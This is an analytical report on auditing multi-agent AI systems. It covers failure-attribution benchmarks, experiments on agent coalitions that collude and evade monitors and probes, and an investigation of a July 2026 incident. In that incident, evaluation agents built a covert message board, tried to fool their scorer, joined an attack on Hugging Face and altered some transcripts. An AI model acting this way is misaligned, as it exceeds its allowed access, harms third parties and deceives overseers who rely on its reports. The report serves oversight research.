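The account data can't show that each agent had a different owner. An owner verifies an agent partly through a post on X, so someone who wanted ten agents could open ten X accounts. If 10,000 people had done this, the data would show 100,000 accounts with one agent each. 71% of the accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description. Throwaway accounts would look like this, but many real people also leave their profiles blank.

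The study's own figures on harmful content give some reason for doubt. Six of the ten agents that produced the most of it had similar records. Between 63.5% and 65.4% of their output counted as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and another 30% to 32% as merely edgy. One person may have run all six, or six strangers may have used the same model with similar prompts. To tell which, an investigator would need other evidence, such as payment records or the network addresses the agents connected from.

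Even if 100,000 strangers each ran one agent, the agents' behaviour would not be independent, because a single edit to Moltbook's instruction file could reach most of the active agents within half an hour.

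## Can an auditor tell which agent caused a failure?

Moltbook's account records could not show who was behind each agent. A developer investigating a failed run of their own system usually has better evidence, often a full trace and sometimes a working copy of the system. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the agent and step responsible for a failure. On failures that occurred naturally, recent methods identify the right agent in about two-thirds of runs and the right step in fewer than half. But researchers define the responsible step in two different ways, so what counts as a right answer varies.

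### Two definitions of the responsible step

Suppose the shop's intake agent works out a refund and writes $900 instead of $90. The checking agent has the order record and could catch the error, but it approves the refund. The payment agent can't refuse an approved refund, so it sends $900.

One definition takes the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that someone can say what the ideal action at each step would have been. The responsible step is then

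min { t : the run failed, but succeeds if the agent at step t takes the ideal action }

The other definition is the one that Chen and colleagues use, which looks for the point of no return:

min { t : every continuation after step t fails }

| Step | Does correcting it save the run? | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake writes $900 | Yes | Yes, if the checking agent catches the error |
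| 2. Checking approves $900 | Yes | No |
| 3. Payment sends $900 | No, because it can't refuse | No |

Under the earliest-correction definition, the intake agent caused the failure at step 1, while under the no-return definition, the checking agent caused it at step 2. The first definition is a better starting point for reducing wrong amounts, and the second for finding out whether the safeguard worked. A report that "the intake agent caused the failure" therefore means little unless it also gives the definition.

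Both definitions are all-or-nothing, so they can be harsh. Under the no-return definition, the checking agent is at fault even if it catches only one such error in a thousand. An auditor with a working copy of the system could instead estimate how much each step lowered the chance of success. Suppose intake gets 10% of amounts wrong and the checking agent catches 60% of those errors. The chance of a correct refund is 96% at the start, 60% after the wrong amount and 0% after the approval, so the approval lowered it more. If the checking agent catches only 5% of errors, the chance goes from 90.5% to 5% to 0%, and the wrong amount accounts for nearly all of the drop.

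A run may also contain several attempts at the same task. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that each attempt can fail because of its own error, so attributing the whole run's failure to a single step is ambiguous however the responsible step is defined.

### The first benchmark

Who&When, a benchmark from May 2025, contains 184 failed runs. CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 126 of them. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents with fixed roles. Experts read the logs and used the earliest-correction definition to agree on which agent and step caused each failure. The logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received.

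The benchmark introduced three ways of having a language model search a log:

- **Whole log.** The model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one step at a time and stops when it thinks it has reached the responsible one.
- **Halving.** The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step is left. A 64-step log takes six decisions.

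Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, list the following accuracies for methods that don't know the task's correct answer:

| Method | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 59.5% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 5.2% |
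| Step by step | 28.3% | 17.8% | 34.3% | 6.9% |
| Halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log was clearly the best way to find the agent at fault. None of the three methods was much use for finding the step, and on the CaptainAgent runs all three did slightly worse at this than random guessing.

### What newer methods add

Liao and colleagues try to separate the original error from its consequences. Their method, EMFA, starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and works backwards through the steps whose information fed into it. A language model then goes forward through those steps and marks where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model judges which one, if fixed, would have prevented the failure.

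The tracing seems to matter a lot. Without the suspects it supplies, step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%.

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network to give every agent and every step a probability of being at fault. The network represents each step using the steps before and after it, combines each agent's steps into a description of that agent, and uses this description to update its representations of the steps. It can therefore give a step a higher probability of being at fault because the step is unusual for the agent that took it.

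ASCon's best-known accuracy figures are 81.0% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 63.3% for identifying the step, but they come from TracerTraj, a collection that also supplied ASCon's training data. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes building TracerTraj by inserting faults into successful runs and having an analyzer agent correct steps in failed ones. On Who&When, with no further training, ASCon's accuracy fell to 45.7% for agents and 20.1% for steps.

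The comparable figures are therefore those for Who&When. In this table, the whole-log GPT-4o and EMFA rows combine the two subsets, weighted by their number of runs:

| Method on all 184 runs | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log, GPT-4o | 56.0% | 12.5% |
| Whole log, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.7% | 22.3% |
| ASCon alone | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's predictions | 67.4% | 43.5% |
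| EMFA, GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% |

The last two rows differ by only two or three runs, which is no real evidence that either method is better. Both do much better than the three original methods. GraphTracer, a model trained for this task in 2025, comes closer to them. Its accuracy works out at about 68% for agents and 39% for steps, based on the results Liao and colleagues list. All of these methods still miss the responsible step more often than they find it. A newer language model doesn't always help. EMFA's step accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs fell from 50% to about 40% with three newer open models in place of GPT-4o, perhaps because Liao and colleagues had developed its prompts with GPT-4o.

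### What fuller traces add

TraceElephant, the collection by Chen and colleagues from April 2026, can't be compared directly with these results. It contains different failures, labels them using the no-return definition, and gives the investigating model the correct answer to the task in its main tests. But Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the traces and repeated the test on the same runs, which shows what each part is worth:

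| What the investigating agent could read | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No descriptions of the system and its agents | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Agents' inputs matter most for finding the step that caused the failure, because an output alone doesn't show what the agent had to work with. Knowing the correct answer to the task also helps. Without it, accuracy with full traces fell to 59% for identifying the agent and 26% for identifying the step.

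Neither the EMFA paper nor the ASCon paper reports results on TraceElephant, so it is unclear whether either method improves when it can read inputs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses 176 of TraceElephant's runs but discards the inputs to match the format of Who&When's runs.

All of these scores measure agreement with human labels, which are uncertain. Before TraceElephant's three annotators discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

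### Testing a suspect by rerunning

An auditor who only reads a log can form no more than a hypothesis about what caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that labeling a finished transcript can't establish whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They cite an earlier study of 150 traces in which failures to verify work were also common in successful runs. If the shop's checking agent skips the price comparison in half of all runs, including successful ones, a skipped comparison in a failed run isn't much evidence that the skip caused the failure.

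In EMFA's last stage, called "counterfactual verification", a model predicts what a repair would have done. The experts who labeled Who&When also relied on judgement, and nobody reran the system to check the model's predictions or the experts' labels. EMFA's score therefore measures only how often the two agree.

To test a suspected step, an auditor restores the run to the point just before it, corrects the step and lets the system continue. This is the intervention test for control, applied to a single moment. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that every later step has to run again, because each may depend on the one that changed. If the auditor corrected $900 to $90 but replayed the checking agent's old answer, the test would not show how that agent responds to the right amount.

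Chen and colleagues tried a limited version. Their investigating agent picked up to three suspected steps, altered the input at each to steer the system away from the error, and observed the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. They did not let the runs finish because many failures came from the system's overall design, and correcting a step often didn't prevent the failure. The test can show that a correction improves the next few steps, but not that the original error caused the run to fail.

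An auditor also has to choose carefully what to correct. If the order database already contains the wrong amount, fixing only the message to the next agent leaves that agent with contradictory information. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that isolated the effect of a damaged environment. Coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from a correct version of the software each time, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs.

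Whether a model corrects an error can depend on who appears to have sent it. In another cited experiment, researchers kept the wording of a false claim the same but presented it as the model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points. An auditor could run the same test in the shop to find out whether the checking agent missed the $900 because of the message's content or its apparent sender.

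### Why one rerun is not enough

A failed run may succeed when rerun, even with no correction. Suppose this happens 20% of the time. If an auditor tries three useless corrections, once each, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

The auditor therefore has to rerun both the corrected and the uncorrected version many times and compare their success rates. If the correction raises success from 20% to 50%, about 40 reruns of each version give a good chance of detecting the difference. If it raises success only to 30%, the auditor needs about 300 of each.

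Chance can also affect benchmarks whose labels come from inserted errors. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,326 failures produced this way. The researchers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserted an error and let the system continue. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only the runs that then failed. This is much stronger evidence for a label than reading the log of a failed run. But if the system would fail 30% of the time from that point anyway, a harmless insertion will also seem to cause a failure 30% of the time. Running the system repeatedly from the same point without the inserted error would show how often it fails anyway.

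Restoring a run exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. They used a fixed program in place of a language model, so any variation had to come from the environment. In one version of the test, the five copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

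The saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, all the differences disappeared. An auditor should therefore compare an uncorrected rerun with the original, since copies can agree with one another and all be wrong. But the final scores never changed, so the experiment doesn't show that imperfect restoration leads auditors to blame the wrong agent.

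### When two faults each suffice

Correcting one step at a time can miss a failure with two causes. In the version of the shop with no orchestrator, the payment agent pays a refund only after the policy agent approves it and the checking agent clears it. A customer is owed a refund, but the policy agent misreads the delivery date and denies it. Independently, the checking agent mistakes her for another customer and reports fraud.

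| Policy agent | Checking agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | No refund |
| Corrected | Wrong | No refund |
| Wrong | Corrected | No refund |
| Corrected | Corrected | Refund |

An auditor who corrects either agent alone will still see the run fail and may clear both. Under the earliest-correction definition, this failure has no responsible step, because no single correction prevents it. Under the no-return definition, the agent that acted first is responsible. If the fraud report had arrived a few seconds earlier, the checking agent would be responsible instead of the policy agent, although neither had behaved differently.

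An auditor can find the two faults only by correcting them together, and n suspected steps give n(n − 1)/2 pairs to test, or 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of any size. Magentic-One's runs in TraceElephant average about 29 model calls. If all 29 are suspect, there are 406 pairs and more than 536 million combinations. At 40 reruns each, the pairs alone would take 16,240 reruns.

A shortlist leaves far fewer combinations to test. EMFA's four suspects have only 15, but an auditor who relies on them will miss any fault that isn't on the list. Alternatively, the auditor can correct every suspected step at once and, if the run then succeeds, undo the corrections one by one. If the failure returns when a correction is undone, the auditor restores that correction. With 29 steps, this takes 30 tests, or 1,200 reruns at 40 per test. In the shop, this method would show that both corrections are necessary.

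This shortcut assumes that extra corrections never do harm, and it finds only one sufficient set of corrections, though there may be others. It also requires someone to know the right action at every step, including steps that change because of an earlier correction. Chen and colleagues leave interventions on several variables at once to future work. Auditors would also need joint tests if the agents had coordinated their misconduct.

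### Central and peer-to-peer runs

Failures may be easier to attribute when one component gives all the orders, but Who&When and TraceElephant can't show whether they are, because neither includes a system whose agents are peers. Magentic-One has an orchestrator, CaptainAgent has a controller that assembles and coordinates each team, and TraceElephant's third system, SWE-Agent, is a single agent whose parts the researchers treat as separate components.

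We can learn little about coordination from the differences between these systems. With full traces, step accuracy in TraceElephant was almost the same for all three systems, at 30 to 31%. EMFA did much better on Who&When's CaptainAgent runs than on its Magentic-One runs, but so did random guessing, which suggests that the Magentic-One logs simply contain more steps to choose from.

Some evidence suggests that central coordination doesn't make failures easy to attribute. In TraceElephant, Magentic-One's failures mostly began early, which Chen and colleagues link to the orchestrator's initial planning and routing. Early errors were also the hardest to find. Step accuracy, the share of errors traced to the correct step, was 8% for errors in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A badly divided task may look sensible until another agent fails to complete its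 part.

Who&When Pro covers 15 agent frameworks, so someone could perhaps sort its runs by how the agents coordinate. A cleaner experiment would run the same agents on the same tasks under an orchestrator and under a peer protocol, insert the same errors, and compare how often investigators find them.

The definitions would also have to change for peer-to-peer runs, because both assume that one agent acts at a time and that there is therefore always an earliest step. If the policy and checking agents make their mistakes in parallel, with no message between them, neither mistake comes first in the causal order. To rerun such a failure, an auditor would have to restore every agent's state from the same point in the exchange, along with any messages not yet delivered.

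## Can an auditor tell when some agents are working together against the rest?

In the refund that failed because of two faults, the policy agent misread a date and the checking agent independently mistook the customer for someone else. If the two had agreed to turn her down, the shop's records could look exactly the same. The two agents would then be a coalition, a subset of agents that pursues its own goal within a larger group. The members of a coalition collude when they coordinate to pursue that goal at the expense of the group's task.

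An auditor who already suspects particular agents can look at what they said to each other and whether they gained from their actions. In experiments, these two kinds of evidence often conflict. If the auditor doesn't know whom to suspect, collusion is much harder to detect.

### Measuring who gained

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, a paper first released in February 2026 and since revised, audit teams of language-model agents on three tasks: dividing up software tickets, scheduling meetings, and moving patients and supplies around hospitals. Each agent controls some of the variables, such as which ticket it will take. A formula turns everyone's choices into a reward for each agent, and the sum of these is the joint reward that all the agents are supposed to maximise. The researchers then calculate

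regret of an agent = (best reward it could have had, with the others' choices fixed) − (reward it got)

coalition advantage = (mean regret of outsiders) − (mean regret of members)

Suppose the shop runs four copies of a refund agent, A to D. Six cases are waiting, worth 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3 points. Each agent picks one case, and if two pick the same case, neither earns anything. A and B privately agree to take the 10-point and 9-point cases. They also falsely tell C and D that the customers in the 8-point and 7-point cases have withdrawn.

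| Agent | Points earned | Best it could have had | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (member) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B (member) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C (outsider) | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| D (outsider) | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The coalition advantage is (2 + 5)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 3.5. The team earns 28 points, when it could have earned 34.

An advantage of 3.5 doesn't prove collusion, because C and D might have picked poor cases without anyone lying to them, so the auditor needs comparison runs in which A and B can't talk privately. The measure can also miss a private deal. If A and B reserve the two best cases but tell no lies, C and D will take the 8-point and 7-point cases. Every agent's regret is then zero, because C and D had nothing better left to choose. The team loses nothing either, so whether this counts as collusion depends on whether the shop cares how the agents divide the work.

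Nakamura and colleagues tested only single-step tasks, in which each agent chooses once. Regret is easy to calculate here because there are no later steps to rerun, but the tasks leave out slow forms of collusion, such as trading favours over several weeks.

### A private channel between two ordinary agents

The main experiment is a swap test of the topology. Nakamura and colleagues took teams of agents with ordinary cooperative instructions, picked two agents at random and gave them a private channel, without hinting that they should collude. They ran the same tasks with only a public channel as a control. They tested 19 language models, with ten random seeds for each. In further runs, they told the two agents to maximise their combined reward. Another model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

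| Change from the control | Not prompted to collude | Prompted to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose at all | 57.89% of models (11 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |
| Judge's score rose by a point or more | 10.53% (2 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |

The first figure is weak evidence that most models collude once they can talk in private. If the channel had no effect, and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 19 would still rise about 32% of the time. The chance of 15 or more rising would be only about 1%.

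The paper's own significance tests support this. Without a prompt to collude, coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31 (95% interval −0.52 to 1.19, one-sided p = 0.25), while the judge's score rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). So the private channel reliably changed what the agents wrote, but there is no good evidence that it changed who gained.

The paper describes this result in two conflicting ways. In the main text, it says that the unprompted agents mostly showed "hidden" collusion, meaning gains without incriminating messages, but in an appendix it concludes that their collusion was mainly in the messages. The conflict seems to come from the thresholds in the table, where any rise in advantage counts but the judge's score has to rise by a full point. The appendix is more convincing because it takes the size of the changes into account.

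GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. Nakamura and colleagues extended its runs from 10 seeds to 50 and found that its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (95% interval 0.07 to 4.30). They chose this model because its advantage had risen a lot in the first runs, and the 50 seeds probably include those runs, so the estimate is likely too high. They call the result exploratory.

Even if the effect were reliable, secrecy might not be the cause. The two agents could also communicate more than their teammates, and might have done better simply by coordinating more. A useful control would give two agents an extra channel that everyone else can read.

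The agents in this experiment also had little reason to work against their teammates. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes competitive games in which agents can accept a secret channel. Those that accepted used the channel to share private information, name targets and promise to protect each other, although no prompt asked for such promises. Competition may therefore matter more than the channel, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

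### When the messages and the actions disagree

Agents can plan to collude and then fail to do it. When Nakamura and colleagues told agents running Kimi K2 to collude, the agents discussed it but often didn't choose the actions that would have benefited them. To check whether other agents had taken the good options first, the researchers let the colluders choose first. This made no significant difference, so the colluders seem to have passed over better options that were available.

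A coalition's plan can also backfire. Some coalitions tried to influence their teammates by claiming authority or offering favours. In the worst cases, this more than doubled the coalition's own regret because its members chose the same task.

An auditor who read only the messages would think these coalitions had succeeded, while one who looked only at the rewards might see nothing to worry about, even though a more capable model with the same plan could do real damage. With GPT-4.1 mini, the messages were weaker evidence than the rewards. Over the 50 seeds, the judge's score rose by only 0.13 points, while the coalition's advantage rose by 2.18.

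Across the 19 unprompted models, the correlation between the two changes was −0.24 (95% interval −0.63 to 0.24). This estimate is too uncertain to show a negative relationship, but it gives an auditor no reason to use one measure in place of the other.

The judge's scores also have problems. On 36 transcripts, the judge agreed with the consensus of human readers about as well as a single human reader did, but the readers often disagreed with one another, particularly about whether agents had planned to deceive or manipulate others. A smaller judge model gave lower scores. The judge may also respond to style, since models whose scores rose tended to be wordier and more willing to coordinate. On the simplest of the judge's three scales, a 2 means "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation", so an average rise of half a point could reflect a good deal of innocent planning.

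Colluding agents sometimes leave little or nothing incriminating for an auditor to read. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated groups of agents that discuss a decision in public and then vote, while some of them secretly push for a particular outcome. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for that outcome in public before the vote. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, studied collusion that arose without instructions. In one environment, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Sellers can also keep prices high by reacting to each other's prices, without exchanging any messages.

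### Equal links, unequal power

The hospital task shows that agents with the same communication links can differ a lot in how much harm they can do together. Every agent can message every other. Most run a single department, such as radiology, and schedule its patients, but one agent, the resource provisioner, moves supplies between hospitals. Nakamura and colleagues instructed some agents to form a coalition, either with the provisioner or among department agents only, and measured normalised regret.

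| Coalition's instructions | Measure | With the provisioner | Departments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain without being noticed | Coalition's regret (lower means it succeeded) | 0.02–0.08 | 0.20–0.32 |
| Harm the team at any cost | Whole team's regret (higher means it succeeded) | 0.16–0.30 | 0.07–0.20 |

The provisioner's power comes from the variables it controls, so a diagram of who can message whom would not reveal this. An auditor should therefore also list the decisions and resources each agent controls. In the refund shop, the intake and policy agents together might get a false refund approved, but a coalition that included the payment agent could also choose where the money went.

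Watching the team's overall results isn't enough to detect a coalition either. When coalitions that included the provisioner sought their own gain, the whole team's regret was between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as for teams with no coalition.

The exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. Each condition had only five random seeds, and the researchers refined the coalition's instructions by hand. Some details were specific to the agent's role, so the provisioner may have had better instructions. Most of the teams ran on a single language model, so the results may not hold for teams that mix models with different permissions and tools.

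### When the auditor doesn't know whom to suspect

To calculate coalition advantage, someone has to know who the members are. In *Colosseum* the researchers do know, because they created the private channel. An auditor of a deployed system may not, and the number of possible coalitions among n agents is

2ⁿ − n − 1

Four agents can form 11 different groups of two or more, and ten agents can form 1,013. If an auditor tests every group of the ten with a method that wrongly flags an innocent group 5% of the time, it will flag about 50 innocent groups on average. Choosing the group with the largest advantage doesn't solve the problem, because some group will always come first, even if only by luck.

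Rose and colleagues look for evidence inside the models instead. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, scores each agent on how closely its internal state resembles that of a known colluder. They combine these scores to judge whether any group is colluding. As far as they know, no way of combining the scores is best for every size of coalition. They trained the probes on committee discussions and tested them on blackjack games in which agents passed hidden signals. The best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

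Mohsin and Rahman argue that scores like this exaggerate what probes can detect. In the usual tests, every colluder has received an instruction to collude and no honest agent has, so a probe can do well by recognising the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe built with Rose and colleagues' published recipe couldn't tell these agents from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers among its honest examples reached 1.00, but dropped to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from what the model read.

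In another test, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts and let each decide whether to join. A probe trained on these choices had an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed, so the activations seem to contain some trace of the decision. The probe was still a weak alarm, catching 45% of attempts when the threshold was set so that 1% of innocent runs raised an alarm. An auditor also needs access to the model's activations to use any of these probes, and a company that rents its models from another usually won't have it.

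### Two remedies

Nakamura and colleagues tested two ways to limit collusion. In one, a language model read the private channel and posted a report on the public message board if it found a coalition. In tests with GPT-5.4 mini agents told to collude, using 40 random seeds, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42, though the 95% interval for the reduction is wide (0.71 to 6.06).

This remedy works only if the auditor knows that the channel exists and can read it. The monitor also had instructions to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, even if it affected no one else, so it would flag two agents who agreed privately just to avoid duplicate work. Because the test used only agents told to collude, it doesn't show how often the monitor would flag innocent ones.

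The other remedy was to let agents check claims against a reliable record. In the meeting task, colluding agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable. Without a record, the other agents believed it in 8 of 40 cases. When every agent had a copy of the colleague's true availability, they believed it in none of the 40 cases, although the colluders sent about as many false messages as before. In the refund example, C and D could check the shop's records and find that the customers hadn't withdrawn. But if A and B simply reserved the best cases for themselves, there would be no false claim to check.

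## What did the July 2026 OpenAI agent incident show about finding who directed whom?

Unlike the researchers in the collusion experiments, OpenAI did not know in July 2026 which of its agents had a private channel. It had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity evaluation, each meant to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Hundreds of agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

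OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. No developer had written an orchestrator or a protocol for this group. The investigators could establish fairly well which agents assigned work to which others, but not how much those assignments changed what the group did.

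### How the group formed

In the evaluation, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a secret string. Some tasks were impossible, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended. All the agents could reach the same internal store of software packages, and agents stuck on impossible tasks began using it to communicate.

On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder passed its notes to this successor, which then started handing out work.

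By then the agents could work out the correct strings. But they believed an automated scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any string obtained the wrong way, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version of the evaluation had no such check.

### Who gave out the work

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July. These figures are uncertain because they combine counts from two ways of identifying assignments.

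The successor reached more agents than its share of assignments suggests, because agents often passed parts of their work on to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

Some of these assignments may have changed little, because many agents were already working on the projects that the successor promoted.

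The best evidence that the successor's assignments mattered comes from a project to learn how the scorer worked. Several agents tried this on the morning of 9 July, but the effort then largely stopped. The successor revived it and appointed a series of agents to run it. Those agents persuaded others that had little budget left to risk failing their own tasks by running experiments. One experiment produced a useful result on 11 July. In another project, though, the agent the successor put in charge made little progress. A different agent later built the working system, apparently in response to a wave of unexplained restarts.

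Agents also made rules for shared resources. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file, or post "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop others from acting. One agent asked whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it, so the rule probably determined what happened. In another case, an agent announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, which made the rule nearly useless.

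Nothing on the board guaranteed that an order came from the agent named as its sender. One agent admitted accidentally posting under another's name. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but only 429 messages, less than 1% of the total, had been signed by the end of 13 July. The investigators traced messages to transcripts and found that each name usually referred to one agent.

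### What led agents to join the attack

The successor was not one of the attack's main coordinators. The founder had asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials, and another agent found some on 10 July. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way into the company's systems. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Other agents became coordinators and divided up the work, but the initial rush seems to have followed the discovery of a way in rather than an order.

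The investigators used a language model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
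| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, which suggests that most agents joined because they already wanted what the attack might provide. The evidence is fairly weak, because the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, and an agent's stated reasons may not have caused its behaviour.

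The evaluation probably had more control over which agents came to the board than any coordinator did. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer may have mattered just as much, since without it they could have submitted the strings they had worked out.

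### What happened when the coordinators stopped

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents that the investigators' language model had classified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Activity on the board then fell sharply.

Too many things changed at once for this to work as a natural swap test. Many agents that weren't coordinators also stopped, probably because some outside process ended their runs. The attack had also failed to produce anything useful for fooling the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

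An investigator could at least separate the effect of losing coordinators from the effect of having fewer agents. Suppose 500 agents were sending 1,000 messages an hour, and 300 of them stopped, including every coordinator. If the other 200 then sent 400 messages an hour, they would be as active as before on average, and the smaller number of agents would explain the whole fall. If they sent only 100, something else must also have reduced their activity, but that might be the lack of results rather than the lack of coordinators.

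Coordinators may also have been easy to replace. On 13 July, after the eleven had gone, another agent was directing others in a renewed effort against OpenAI's package store. Agents could also replace the board. After OpenAI wiped an earlier one on 6 July, agents began communicating through the store again by a different method within about 20 hours of the new runs starting.

A proper test would rerun the episode many times, stopping only the coordinators in some runs and the same number of ordinary agents in others. The investigators couldn't do this because about 95% of the agents involved had run on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated.

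### How the investigators traced the messages

The investigators had 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. To find out how much activity the transcripts covered, they drew random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for where an agent wrote each one.

| Transcripts | Messages sampled | Result |
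|---|---|---|
| About 285, selected by searching for signs of the attack | About 300 concerning the attack, in a check by OpenAI | 25% traced to the agent that wrote them |
| About 1,300, mostly selected by searching for use of the board | 100 of any kind | 93 traced to the exact action, and 6 more to an agent only |

OpenAI thought the first set actually covered about 30% of the activity, since the search missed some matches. For the larger set, the investigators conclude that its agents produced well over 95% of the board's messages and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity. These conclusions are reasonable, although a sample of 100 messages leaves some room for error. The investigators traced 99 of them to an agent, which is compatible with a true share between about 95% and almost 100%. They traced 93 to an exact action, which is compatible with a true share between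 about 86% and 97%.

The sample can't include messages that never reached the main board, so the investigators also searched the transcripts for other channels. They found some, including external services, but think these carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

The wider coverage corrected an important mistake. When the investigators had only the first 285 transcripts, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, meant a phase of some large project. It was part of the names of the founder and the successor, so the investigators had read many references to a leading coordinator without recognising it as an agent.

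Transcripts also helped to distinguish copying from independent invention. On 9 July, an agent created a "mailbox", a folder where others could leave it messages. About five hours later, another agent did the same. The investigators believe the second agent had the idea independently, because its reasoning describes the mailbox as a new convention that it might introduce. Someone who saw only the board could easily have concluded that it copied the first. The earliest clear copy the investigators found came later, when an agent inspected another agent's mailbox and then made its own.

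The order of events was harder to establish, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. The investigators found moments when an agent had seen the actual time and assumed that the steps between them were evenly spaced. If step 100 came at 10:00 and step 200 at 11:00, they would put step 150 at 10:30, even if one slow step had taken most of the hour. When they checked their estimates, partly against 20 exact times from OpenAI, most were quite accurate. But if two agents started similar work a few minutes apart, an error could reverse the apparent direction of influence. An auditor doesn't need timestamps to establish the order when one agent has read another's message, because the message must have been written first.

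Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempted alterations it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Because agents can alter transcripts, an auditor should check traces against records that the agents couldn't change.

### Language models as audit assistants

Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

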